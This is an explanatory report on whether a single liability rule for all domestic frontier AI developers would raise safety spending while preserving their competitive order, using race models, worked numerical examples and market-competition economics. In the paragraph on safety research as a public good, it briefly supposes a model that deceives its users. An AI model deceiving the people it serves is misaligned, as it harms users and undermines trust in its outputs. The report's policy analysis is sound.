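# Equal liability for all domestic AI developers: whether it raises safety without changing who leads

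## Liability, safety spending and competition between AI developers

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused to others. It applies to drivers, doctors and factory owners, and in principle to companies that build artificial intelligence. A handful of firms known as frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. These firms compete closely, and safety work takes money and time. Economists have long argued that a firm takes more care when it has to pay for the harm it does. It is less clear whether this holds when a careful firm may fall behind its competitors, and whether putting every firm in the country under the same rule helps.

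### How the prospect of paying changes a firm's choices

Even without liability, a developer has some reason to protect its own customers. As the law professor Weil (2025) notes in *The Case for AI Liability*, customers who get hurt can leave or demand compensation. People who never dealt with the developer have no such leverage. If an AI agent empties a stranger's bank account, the developer keeps the revenue from the agent and the stranger bears the loss. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction and so is not reflected in the product's price.

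Liability can give a developer a financial reason to run safety tests. Suppose an extra round of testing before a release costs $3 million and lowers the chance of an accident from 4 percent to 1 percent, and the accident would do $200 million of harm to outsiders. Expected harm (the chance times the sum) falls from $8 million to $2 million, so $3 million of testing avoids $6 million of harm. A developer that pays for none of the harm saves $3 million by skipping the tests, so it skips them. A developer that must pay for all of the harm runs the tests, because skipping them costs it $8 million in expected damages, while testing costs $5 million ($3 million for the tests and $2 million for the remaining risk).

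But liability encourages caution only up to a point. The firm would skip a second round of tests at the same price, because lowering the chance from 1 percent to half a percent would save only $1 million in expected damages. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, gives the general version. Let *x* be spending on care, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident given that spending, and *h* the harm. A firm that pays for all harm picks *x* to minimise *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, which is the same sum that society would want to minimise. The result assumes that the firm can pay *h*. A firm with too few assets to do so (lawyers call it judgment-proof) has a weaker reason to be careful.

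### Negligence, strict liability and damages

The example used strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. The law mostly reserves this rule for unusually dangerous activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil offers two such cases as a model for frontier AI. People who blast rock with dynamite or keep a pet tiger must compensate anyone they injure, however careful they were.

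Under negligence, the more common rule, a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. One measure of reasonable care is the Hand formula, familiar from teaching material such as Harvard's *legal theory*, which compares the cost of a precaution with the probability of the loss times its size. By that measure, the $3 million of testing is reasonable care because it prevents $6 million of expected harm. A developer that tests owes nothing if an accident happens anyway, while one that skips testing faces $8 million in expected damages. The developer therefore tests under negligence, as it does under strict liability, but the remaining $2 million of expected harm falls on the victims instead of the developer.

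That difference also affects how much risky activity firms undertake. Shavell shows that under negligence firms do too much of it, even when they take care, because they don't pay for the harm that still occurs. Courts also tend to judge care narrowly. They ask whether a driver was drunk or speeding, but rarely whether the trip was worth the risk. Similarly, Weil expects courts to check whether an AI developer used established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built the system at all given what anyone knew about making it safe. This affects safety delay, the time a developer adds before release to make its system safer. In an interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he says he wants a developer that doubts its system to wait six months for better tools if necessary. Strict liability gives the developer a reason to wait, but negligence may not if everyone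 else in the industry would have released the system.

Courts can award two kinds of damages. Compensatory damages aim to leave the victim as well off as if the injury had never happened. Punitive damages are added on top. US courts award them only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution's due process clause limits their size relative to the compensatory award. Awarding more than compensation can make economic sense when injurers sometimes escape liability. If victims can trace only half of all accidents to the developer responsible, a $200 million award deters no more than a $100 million award that was certain to be paid, and doubling the award restores the incentive. Weil would go further and use punitive damages to charge a developer for catastrophes that its system risked but did not cause.

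In the United States these rules belong to tort law, the law of civil wrongs other than breach of contract. It is mostly state common law, meaning that judges in each state have built it up case by case. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, describe it as 50 closely related bodies of law that legislatures can change by statute, and they expect states to differ on matters such as a developer's liability when criminals misuse its model. No special AI law has to exist before someone can sue. According to Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today, and no state's courts have clearly settled whether software counts as a product, which could bring in stricter rules. Courts have begun to hear the first major batch of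 suits, many of them about suicides that chatbots allegedly encouraged. The American Law Institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a project to set out how such rules should work, was still at the drafting stage in June 2026. Equal liability, one rule for every developer in the country, is therefore something that legislatures or courts would have to bring about. (A patchwork might come close to it in practice, since frontier developers all sell across the country and would face much the same mix of state rules.)

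### Why a developer that slows down alone loses ground

Extra testing also takes time. If the tests in the example take two months, a rival that skips them releases two months sooner. Some writers call this slowdown an "alignment tax", as does *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic paper on the race to build AI with general human-level abilities.

In a current lawsuit, the estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after using ChatGPT, alleges that OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google's Gemini by one day and squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. No court has yet tested this allegation, but it shows how little time a firm may stand to gain by cutting its testing short.

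A safety delay hurts a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize more when winning depends more on arriving early. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models this with a contest function, a formula that turns developers' arrival dates into chances of winning. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 1.08. Three developers who are level each have a one-in-three chance. If only one of them adds six months of safety delay, its chance in the model falls to about 24 percent and each rival's rises to 38 percent. If all three add six months, each still has a one-in-three chance, because only differences in arrival dates count. Gan chose the 1.08 so that developers in the model would put half their computing power into research, and did not estimate it from market data. Delaying alone would reduce a developer's chance far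 more in a winner-take-all market, and would barely reduce it in a market where customers switch easily.

Earlier editions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to bring the risk from its models down to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. The current edition (2026) drops that commitment. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others pressed on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now separates what it will do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to doing alone. It also makes some commitments conditional on its competitors doing the same. A company has an obvious interest in describing burdensome promises as impossible to keep alone, so the policy is weak evidence of how far a pause would really set a developer back, though it is better evidence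 of how at least one frontier developer treats the choice. Anthropic (2026) has also clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but it declines to bind itself in advance.

There is also a little experimental evidence. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that unsafe choices depended on both a player's position in the race and the opponent's behaviour. The race was short and stylised, and these findings came from exploratory analyses. The researchers list liability among the mechanisms that still need testing.

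*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early formal model of the problem, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, and the winner's precautions determine the chance that its AI succeeds instead of causing a disaster. Teams cut precautions in response to one another until none gains by cutting further, by which point very few may be left. The danger grows when teams mind more about a rival winning, when they know more about one another's capabilities (which surprised the researchers), and usually when there are more teams. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all choose the same level of precautions, and each team's chance of winning is the same as if none had cut precautions. The model does not include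 courts, and as Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) point out in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, a disaster in it hurts every team equally, whereas a damages award falls on the developer that caused the harm.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the same trap without modeling it: every company invests less in safety than it would prefer, and their relative positions stay about the same. The hope behind equal liability is that their positions would also stay about the same if they all invested more.

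### Equal rules, equal exposure and an unchanged ranking

Would a single liability rule for all domestic developers make it more expensive for each of them to cut back on safety without changing their ranking? Ranking here means the order in which developers are expected to reach a given capability or win the market.

Suppose two identical developers face the choice in the testing example, and a two-month head start is worth *V* to the developer that has it and costs the other the same amount. Without liability, both skip the tests. Under strict liability for both, a developer that skips them saves $3 million and improves its position by *V*, but adds $6 million in expected damages. Both therefore test if *V* is below $3 million and skip if it is above, whatever each expects the other to do. Neither gains on the other in either case, but safety improves only if they test. If only one developer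 were liable and *V* were $2 million, the liable developer would test, its rival would not, and the liable developer would fall two months behind.

Real developers are not identical, so an equal rule, equal exposure and an unchanged ranking do not always occur together as they do in the example. An equal rule applies the same legal standard to everyone. Equal exposure means that every developer can expect to lose the same amount through liability, given the chance of harm and the sum a court could actually make it pay. Under the same rule, a company whose agents move money between bank accounts probably has more exposure than one that sells a writing aid. The ranking can change even when exposure is equal. Suppose two developers have the same damages at stake, but one has a large testing team and finishes in a month while the other needs four. If the slower tester was only two months ahead,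 it loses first place. The ranking can also stay the same when exposure is unequal. A developer a year ahead could have much more exposure than its rivals, spend two extra months on safety because of it, and still finish first.

Liability can also shrink the lead, the time by which one developer is ahead of the next, without changing the order. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of its only rival, and liability delays the leader by four months and the rival by one. The lead shrinks to three months, and on Gan's formula the leader's chance of winning falls from about 61 to 56 percent. A shorter lead can also make the leader less safe. When all teams know each other's capabilities in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the most capable team always wins, but it takes fewer precautions the closer the runner-up is. A liability rule could therefore, in principle, lose some of its intended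 safety benefit even if the order stays the same.

Supporters of equal liability argue that it works like a minimum safety standard for every developer, making them all more careful without changing their ranking. Critics worried about smaller firms argue that an equal rule favours the largest developers, which can afford legal costs and damages that would bankrupt a start-up. Sceptics argue that no liability rule will slow a race for a dominant position, because winning is worth more than any damages a court could impose.

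## The case that equal liability makes every developer safer and leaves the order unchanged

Supporters of equal liability expect it to lead every developer in the country to take some extra time for safety, which would give the public safer systems. Customers choose among developers by comparing them, so a delay that everyone shares would not change the developers' order.

### Who holds which premise

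The argument needs four premises:

- Developers take too little care because other people bear much of the harm.
- Developers would take more care if they had to pay for that harm.
- A developer that takes more care on its own loses ground to its rivals.
- Developers that all take more care together keep their places.

Several writers defend some of these premises, but none of them makes the whole argument for equal liability alone.

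In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) considers the risk to outsiders the core problem of frontier AI and argues that liability addresses it directly. In an AXRP interview, he describes liability as a "misalignment tax" that he hopes would be larger than the alignment tax on careful developers. If it is, a developer saves more in avoided damages than it loses by being slower.

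But Weil doesn't claim that liability ends the race. In the same article, he grants that there are "plausibly arms race dynamics" that his account of the problem doesn't fully capture. In *The limits of liability* (2024), he also lists winner-take-all races separately from the harms that liability corrects. He looks to other tools, such as antitrust exemptions and international coordination, to reduce racing.

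The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, wants state product liability laws to cover frontier developers. It argues that these companies alone control the design, training data and testing of their models, yet face the least accountability when a model does harm. This argument also doesn't depend on whether liability changes which developer leads.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) and Friedman's *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025), a developer that is careful when its rivals are not risks falling behind them. Friedman cites the example of Elon Musk, the head of xAI, who said he had dragged his feet on AI and humanoid robots until he realised that they were coming with or without him. But Friedman does not conclude that an equal rule would be enough. He wants all frontier developers to share the cost when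 one of them causes a catastrophe it cannot pay for.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the clearest support for the premise that developers keep their places if they all take more care. It describes the same race to the bottom on safety that Armstrong and colleagues model. Once all companies have cut their safety work, each has "a similar position in the race" to the one it would have had if all had stayed careful, but every system is riskier. By the same reasoning, companies should keep their places if they all restore that work together.

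Askell and colleagues also ask why drug companies, which gain a great deal from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom in the same way. They think the most plausible explanation is that liability, regulation and market forces make companies in established industries bear more of the cost of their safety failures. Together these raise the "bottom" to a level that regulators and consumers generally accept. This comes closest to the full argument for equal liability. But they infer this explanation rather than test it, and they don't separate the effect of liability from that of regulation and market forces. Regulation might account for most of the difference, since a drug company generally can't sell a new drug until a regulator approves it.

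For AI, Askell and colleagues mainly recommend cooperation within the industry, such as joint safety research and standards that companies have a reason to keep. Several leading developers have since adopted common safety measures voluntarily, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds limited evidence on how effective these are in the long term. A liability rule doesn't rely on goodwill. According to the newsletter Hyperdimensional, in a series on how AI liability should work, some supporters believe liability is necessary to create a "race to the top" on safety. The argument here requires only that developers stop gaining from being less safe than the others.

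### A model with two developers

A small model can illustrate how the premises fit together. Its contest function comes from Gan, but the model is not a result from the literature.

Two developers, A and B, compete for a commercial prize worth *Π*, and A is six months ahead. Each chooses how many months, *s*, to delay release for safety. A developer that arrives in month *T* has a weight of exp(−*κT*), where *κ* (kappa) sets how much timing matters. Its chance *p* of winning is its weight divided by the sum of both weights. At Gan's value of 0.075 per month, which corresponds to his factor of 1.08, A's six-month lead gives it a 61 percent chance of winning and leaves B with 39 percent.

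Delay makes a developer's system safer. The chance that the system causes a major accident starts at *h* and falls to *h* · exp(−*βs*) after *s* months. With *β* (beta) at 0.1 per month, each month of safety work removes about a tenth of the remaining risk. If the accident happens, the developer pays damages of *L*. Its expected payoff is the prize times its chance of winning, minus the damages times the chance of an accident:

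*Πp* − *Lh* · exp(−*βs*)

One more month of delay saves the developer *βLh* · exp(−*βs*) in expected damages. It costs the developer *Πκp*(1 − *p*) in expected prize money. The term *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when the developer's chance is 50 percent, because a month matters most in an even race. A developer keeps waiting while the saving is larger than the cost, and stops when the two are equal, which happens at

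*s* = (1/*β*) · ln[ *Lhβ* / (*Πκp*(1 − *p*)) ]

With two developers, B's chance of winning is one minus A's, so *p*(1 − *p*) is the same for both (0.61 × 0.39, or about 0.24). A month of delay therefore lowers B's chance of winning by as much as it would lower A's, even though A is ahead. If *L* and *h* are also the same for both, the formula gives both the same delay, and A's lead does not change.

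Suppose the prize is worth $100 billion, each system starts with a 10 percent chance of causing a major accident, and the damages would be $500 billion. At the start, a month of delay saves each developer about $5 billion in expected damages and costs it $1.8 billion in expected prize money, so both wait. Each stops waiting after 10.3 months, when another month would save only the $1.8 billion it costs. By then each system's chance of causing an accident has fallen to 3.6 percent, and A's chance of winning is still 61 percent.

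Neither developer would gain by skipping its delay. The table gives B's expected payoff, in billions of dollars, if each developer either waits 10.3 months or doesn't wait at all.

| | No liability | Both liable for $500 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 38.9 | 21.1 |
| B skips, A waits | 58.0 | 8.0 |
| B waits, A skips | 22.7 | 4.9 |
| Both skip | 38.9 | −11.1 |

Without liability, each company does better by skipping the delay, whatever the other does. Both skip it, and B can expect $38.9 billion, the same as if both had waited. With liability, B does better by waiting, whatever A does. Askell and colleagues similarly say that liability lowers what a company can expect to gain by neglecting safety to get ahead. In their analysis, a company often needs some confidence that its rivals will be careful before it is careful itself. B doesn't need that confidence in this example, because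 it does better by waiting even if A skips the delay.

If the law made only A liable, A would wait about 10 months and B would not wait, so A would arrive four months after B instead of six months before it. A's chance of winning would drop from 61 to about 42 percent, and B's system would keep its 10 percent chance of causing an accident. A would be almost exactly as careful as under the equal rule, because it waits on account of the damages it might owe, whether or not B might owe them too. The equal rule makes B wait as well, which makes B's system safer and preserves A's lead.

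The damages also have to be large enough to make developers wait. With these numbers, an award below about $178 billion produces no delay, because even the first month of waiting would cost a developer more in prize money than it saved in damages. The order and the risk would both stay the same. Above that level, each doubling of the damages adds seven months and halves the remaining risk, so an award of $1 trillion would lead each developer to wait 17 months and lower the chance of an accident to 1.8 percent. These results assume that both developers could pay such sums and that their systems are equally risky.

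### One developer's restraint compared with a common rule

Gan makes a similar comparison in a more detailed model with three developers, each of which decides how much of its computing power to put into research on more capable models. When they race, each puts in 50 percent, and the chance of a catastrophe during the period he models is 75 percent. He then has one developer cut its research to 0.06 percent, the share that would be best for the three together if all adopted it. The other two slow down, but only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. If a common rule holds all three to 0.06 percent, the chance falls to 6 percent. One developer's restraint achieves 27 percent of the common rule's reduction.

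Milder restraint has much the same result. If one developer goes down to 10 percent, its rivals stay at 46 percent and the chance of catastrophe falls to 68 percent. If all three do so, the chance falls to 52 percent. Gan finds that rivals may even speed up in response to a small amount of restraint if the prize is small relative to what each company is worth regardless of who wins.

These numbers describe a scenario and are not measurements. The 75 percent, for instance, comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan's common rule also differs from liability because it limits research directly, like a speed limit.

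Under a speed limit, someone has to detect and punish cheating. As Gan points out, equal compliance preserves everyone's relative arrival, so a developer that secretly speeds up still improves its odds. Under liability, a developer that hurries raises the damages it can expect to pay, even if nobody is watching at the time. If B in the two-developer model skipped its delay while A waited, it would gain $19 billion in expected prize money and owe $32 billion more in expected damages. Gan's results support the premise that caution achieves more when every developer shares it well, but they don't show whether liability would get developers to share it.

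### Three or more developers

With three developers, equal liability no longer preserves the lead exactly. Suppose that once everyone has chosen a delay, the leader has a 50 percent chance of winning and each of two rivals has 25 percent. Then *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 for the leader and about 0.19 for each rival. A month of delay costs the leader $1.9 billion in expected prize money and a rival $1.4 billion, because it reduces the rival's chance of winning by less. With the same prize, damages and starting risk as before, the leader waits 9.8 months and each rival waits 12.7 months, 2.9 months longer.

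Equal liability therefore preserves the order of developers but slightly favors the leader, whose lead grows. In this example the leader starts about 6.4 months ahead and finishes 9.2 months ahead, and its chance of winning rises from 45 to 50 percent. The lead also grows with any larger number of equally liable developers, because whoever is ahead has more to lose from a month of delay and so waits less. No developer overtakes another as long as *β* is at least as large as *κ*, as it is here.

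The effect of a longer lead on safety is less clear. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a longer lead can make the leader more careful. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), which also models an AI race formally, similarly finds that a developer with a large enough advantage can win while being very safe, and that subsidies that help rivals catch up can backfire if making a system safer greatly reduces its performance. In the three-developer example, though, the leader waits less before releasing its system, which therefore has a 3.8 percent chance of causing an accident, compared with 2.8 percent for each rival's system.

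### Whether a shared delay costs nobody ground

In both Gan's model and the two-developer model, only differences in arrival dates matter. This assumption comes from the contest function they use, the logit. Gan notes that no other contest function in one standard classification has this property.

A market could easily work differently. If the odds of winning depend on the ratio of the developers' arrival times instead of the difference, an equal delay lowers the leader's chance without changing the order. Suppose A is due to arrive in 12 months and B in 18, which gives A a 60 percent chance of winning. If both are delayed by 10.3 months, A arrives in 22.3 months and B in 28.3. A is still six months ahead, but its chance falls to 56 percent.

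Which version is closer to the truth depends on why a head start is valuable. If customers tend to stay with the first good model they adopt, six months alone in the market is worth about the same whenever it begins. If a head start mostly reflects a technical advantage that fades as rivals learn, it shrinks while the leader waits. Askell and colleagues point out that arriving later can be an advantage, because a late entrant can learn from the front-runner's research and knows more about the market and the regulations. Where that is true, developers have less reason to cut safety, and a careful developer loses less by acting alone.

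Askell and colleagues also warn that AI development may be a perpetual race to stay ahead. The two-developer model has only one release and one prize. In a perpetual race, two developers could delay a release by the same number of months and still change places later, for instance if the one with less cash in reserve can't afford to train its next model while it waits for revenue from the delayed one.

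### Whether liability brings enough extra care

Baumann and Heine (2013), in *Innovation, Tort Law, and Competition*, find that competition to introduce new products leads firms to launch too early, which makes severe product risks more likely than they should be. One of their examples is a drug company under pressure to be first with a new cancer drug. They conclude that compensation for the harm may not be enough, and that courts may need punitive damages to slow the race.

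The two-developer model suggests that an equal rule with ordinary damages could make both developers safer and keep their order, but still leave both releasing too early. Shavell's result, that a liable firm minimises the same total cost as society would, assumes that what a firm spends on care is also a cost to society. In a race, much of what one developer loses by taking care goes to its rival. When A waits another month, it loses $1.8 billion in expected prize money and B gains the same amount. Society may also lose something because a useful product arrives later, but that is a separate cost. A counts the whole $1.8 billion as a loss and so releases too early, and B does the same. Larger damages would fix this in the model, but in practice a developer that tested its system for a few months less than it should have is unlikely to meet the US threshold for punitive damages.

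Liability can also reduce safety spending by lowering profits. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that provides an AI model and the firms that build products on it. Making the provider liable for accidents raises safety investment directly because accidents cost more, but it also lowers everyone's profits, so they can afford less safety investment. Which effect is larger depends on the nature of the safety-related costs. In one case, the provider passes its liability on through higher access fees, and nobody's investment changes. The two-developer model leaves out the effect of lower profits on safety investment. Liability cuts B's expected payoff from $38.9 billion to $21.1 billion even when both wait, and a real developer with those prospects might raise less money from investors, including money for safety.

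A cost that every developer faces does not necessarily improve safety. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, raising the price of computing power for all developers improves safety only if safety responds more strongly, in percentage terms, to spending on safety than to spending on performance. Developers use the same chips for safety and capability research, so a higher price makes both more expensive. Liability avoids part of this problem because developers pay for the harm itself, so one that finds a cheaper way to prevent accidents keeps the savings.

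A developer does not keep all the benefits of its safety research if rivals can copy the method. Weil describes safety research as a public good, because a discovery is hard to keep secret and one developer's use of it leaves no less for the others. Suppose developer A delays a release to find out how to stop a model from deceiving its users, and developer B learns the technique. B's expected damages fall as well, but A earns nothing from that, so each would prefer the other to do the research. Weil suggests prizes and subsidies to make up for this. Copying could also change the ranking, since a developer that can use its rival's safety methods needs less delay and may close part of the gap.

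## The case that an equal rule favours the largest developers

In the two-developer model, damages were the only cost of liability. Real developers also pay for lawyers, record-keeping and insurance, and critics of AI liability argue that large companies can afford these costs more easily than small ones. If so, an equal rule could change the developers' ranking by weakening those already behind.

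### The critics and Weil's reply

In *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*, Frazier (2025), a legal scholar at the University of Texas, objects to liability rules that differ from state to state. AI companies sell the same product across the country, so each state that passes its own law adds to their legal work. When Frazier wrote, lawmakers were considering more than 1,000 bills on AI, most of them in the states, and it was unclear what phrases like "reasonable protections" would require. Large labs have compliance teams to deal with this, while a small company may lack the money and expertise. Frazier also worries that states with little technical knowledge could enforce their laws disproportionately against small companies. However, a single national liability rule would also avoid the fifty different regimes he wants Congress to prevent.

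Lyons (2025), in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, objects to any liability law written specially for AI. He expects such laws to let a few companies dominate the industry, because big technology firms can pay for testing and audits, and for the lawyers and insurance that reduce the threat of lawsuits. But he accepts applying ordinary negligence law to AI, and a start-up would need lawyers and insurance under that too. The venture capital firm a16z, which has a stake in the matter because it invests in start-ups, argues that start-ups can't easily keep a product out of one state or pass their costs on to consumers.

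The policy writer Dean Ball worries more about the whole software industry than about its smaller firms. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he points out that many innovative technologies, including COVID vaccines and SpaceX's rocket launches, developed under liability waivers. Software companies have mostly avoided liability by disclaiming it in the contracts users accept. Ball thinks tort suits could bring the industry's growth to a "dramatic halt". Even so, he doubts AI developers will keep this protection much longer, and he isn't sure they should.

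One compromise Ball suggests would protect developers from lawsuits if they follow the industry's best practices. A start-up that trusts its own approach to safety could ignore those practices and rely on insurance. Ball's main complaint doesn't imply that the ranking of developers would change, since a rule that held back every developer equally would leave a smaller industry with the same leader.

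Weil replies to Frazier that tort law varies less between states than other kinds of regulation, because judges everywhere work from the same basic principles of negligence. In his view, strict liability avoids this variation altogether, because it prescribes no procedures that could differ between states. He also sees a case for a federal liability rule. He answers the complaint about differing rules well, but doesn't directly address what it costs a small company to defend itself in court under any rule.

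### Legal costs and the size of the firm

If defending lawsuits and keeping the necessary records cost every developer $20 million a year, that would be 0.2 percent of revenue for a developer with $10 billion in sales and 20 percent for one with $100 million. Economists call this a fixed cost because it doesn't grow with sales. In practice legal costs are only partly fixed, since a company with more users probably attracts more lawsuits.

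Damages grow with use much more directly than legal costs do. If two chatbots cause harm equally often per user, a developer with 1 percent of the users can expect to owe about 1 percent of the damages, and it may pay less than it owes if it has too little money. So the disproportionate burden on a small firm comes mostly from the cost of the legal process.

Litigation should be cheaper under strict liability than under negligence. A developer accused of negligence has to show what it tested and why that was reasonable, which takes records and expert witnesses. As Weil points out, a court applying strict liability doesn't need to decide whether the developer was careful, so part of that fixed cost goes away. The two sides can still spend years disputing whether the AI system caused the harm and how much the damages should be.

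Fixed costs threaten start-ups more than they threaten a frontier developer in second or third place. A company that can spend $100 million on computing power for one model can probably find $20 million for lawyers. Equal liability could therefore leave the ranking of the top developers unchanged while making it harder for new ones to join them. That would be bad for competition but not necessarily for safety, because in the model of Armstrong and colleagues the danger usually grows with the number of teams.

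### Gaining from a cost that one also bears

A large firm may welcome a cost increase that also applies to itself. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) analyse a market with one dominant firm and many small competitors. If the dominant firm tried to drive the others out by selling below cost, it would lose more money than they would in the meantime. Raising their costs is safer because the small firms cut production, the price goes up, and the dominant firm profits at once, even if nobody leaves the market.

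A dominant firm gains from such a burden if, at its original level of sales, the burden raises the price it can charge by more than it raises its average cost. Suppose a new product standard makes each additional unit $4 more expensive for the small firms to produce, and the price rises by $3 as they cut back production. If the standard adds $1 to the dominant firm's average cost, the firm earns $2 more on every unit it sells.

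Salop and Scheffman list product standards and other government regulations among the possible means. They also cite the economist Oliver Williamson's analysis of an industry-wide wage agreement. Every firm had to pay the agreed wages, but the small firms' costs rose more because they relied more on labour, while the dominant firms relied more on machinery. Even a cost increase that is equal for every firm can raise the whole industry's profits if newcomers can't easily enter, the increase makes additional units more expensive than average ones, and customers keep buying at the higher price.

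If AI liability worked like this, the largest developers should want more of it, but their behaviour in Illinois doesn't fit that prediction well. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI backed a bill, SB 3444, under which frontier developers would not be liable for killing or seriously injuring 100 or more people, or for more than $1 billion in property damage. Anthropic opposed it, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". OpenAI apparently expected to lose more from liability for catastrophes than it would gain from the harm that liability did to its rivals. The bill is an imperfect test, though, because it wouldn't have removed liability for everyone. According to PPC Land, it covers models that took more than 10²⁶ computational operations or more than $100 million of computing power to train, so it would protect companies such as OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic and Meta.

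### Equal costs can widen or narrow the gap

Two textbook models give opposite answers about what an equal added cost does to a leader's position.

The first is Cournot competition, in which each firm decides how much to sell and the price falls as total sales rise. Let the price be *P* = 1 − *Q*, where *Q* is total sales, and let the leader's cost per unit be 0.1 and its rival's 0.3. A firm with cost *c*ᵢ facing a competitor with cost *c*ⱼ sells

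*q*ᵢ = (1 − 2*c*ᵢ + *c*ⱼ)/3

The leader sells 0.367 and the rival 0.167, which gives the leader 69 percent of the market. If liability adds 0.2 to each firm's cost per unit, both sell 0.067 less. The rival loses a much larger proportion of its sales because it sold less to begin with, so the leader's share rises to 75 percent. An added cost of 0.5 brings the rival's sales to zero.

The second model is a Tullock contest, in which two developers compete for a prize worth *V* and each one's chance of winning is its share of their total effort, which could be research. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be the two developers' efforts, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ their costs per unit of effort. One more unit of effort raises the first developer's expected prize by *Vx*₂/(*x*₁ + *x*₂)², so it keeps adding effort until this equals *c*₁. The second developer does the same with its own cost. Dividing one condition by the other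 gives *x*₁/*x*₂ = *c*₂/*c*₁, so the first developer's chance of winning is *c*₂/(*c*₁ + *c*₂).

If each unit of effort costs the leader 1 and its rival 2, the leader wins with probability 2/3. Adding 1 to both costs lowers this probability to 3/5, because the rival's cost is then only 1.5 times the leader's instead of twice. Doubling both costs keeps the ratio at two to one, so the probability stays at 2/3.

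| Model and change in costs | Leader's cost | Rival's cost | Leader's share or chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cournot, at the start | 0.1 | 0.3 | 69% |
| Cournot, 0.2 added to both | 0.3 | 0.5 | 75% |
| Cournot, 0.5 added to both | 0.6 | 0.8 | 100% |
| Cournot, both doubled | 0.2 | 0.6 | 100% |
| Tullock, at the start | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| Tullock, 1 added to both | 2 | 3 | 60% |
| Tullock, both doubled | 2 | 4 | 67% |

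Damages for accidents after release raise the cost of serving each customer, so the Cournot example fits them better. Extra testing during development raises the cost of research, which is closer to the contest. A frontier developer sells products while competing to build the next AI model, so an equal rule could raise the leader's market share but lower its chance of building that model first.

A larger market share can come with a lower profit. In the Cournot example, the leader's profit falls by a third when both firms' costs rise by 0.2, and by 70 percent when they rise by 0.5, even though the larger increase leaves it with the whole market. In the contest, when both developers' costs rise by 1, the trailing developer's expected payoff, net of the cost of its effort, rises from 11 to 16 percent of the prize, because both developers reduce their effort and it wins more often. The leader's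 expected payoff falls from 44 to 36 percent.

A fixed cost can turn the Cournot result in the leader's favour. If the firms have their original costs of 0.1 and 0.3, and each must also pay 0.03 a year for lawyers regardless of its sales, the rival closes because it earns only 0.028 before this bill. The leader then raises its price from 0.47 to 0.55 and, after paying its own lawyers, earns 28 percent more than before the rule. This is Salop and Scheffman's idea with an identical bill for both firms. But it requires a bill larger than the rival's entire profit, which is easier to imagine for a start-up than for a frontier developer.

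### Who finally pays

A developer that pays damages may pass part of the cost on to its customers. When both firms' costs rise by 0.2 in the Cournot example, the price rises by 0.13, so customers pay two-thirds of the added cost on each unit they buy. If the rival alone faced the extra 0.2, the price would rise by only 0.07 and the rival would lose four-fifths of its sales. Small firms are therefore more likely to be able to pass on a cost that their large competitors also bear, which counts in favour of an equal rule and against a16z's blanket claim.

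Many of an AI developer's customers are businesses that build their own products on its model. Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* uses the example of competing travel agencies whose customer-service chatbots might give bad legal advice. In this example, the agencies bargain with the developer over a fee for each unit of text the model processes. If the law moves part of the existing accident costs to the developer, the fee rises to cover them. An agency that saves $500,000 a year in accident costs pays $500,000 more in fees, so nobody's profits change.

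New liability, such as letting outsiders sue for losses they used to bear themselves, reduces profits. Whether safety investment rises or falls depends on the product of two quantities. The first is the accident cost that safety work can reduce, which new liability raises. The second is the gap between the most that any customer would pay and the cost of providing even a perfectly trained system. New liability shrinks this gap if some accidents are unavoidable. If it raises the first quantity by 40 percent and cuts the second by 60 percent, for example, the product falls to 56 percent of its old value, and safety investment falls too. If safety work could prevent all the accidents, the gap would not shrink and investment would rise.

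This model has only one developer, so it can't show which of several competitors would gain. Tsoy sketches an extension with several developers, in which customers pay lower fees because they can threaten to switch, but safety investment stays the same. The extension has to assume some obstacle to switching, because otherwise the developers would undercut one another until none made a profit. The model also leaves out catastrophic risk. A developer can add the expected cost of bad travel advice to its fees, but the damages from a catastrophe could be far more than its customers would agree to cover.

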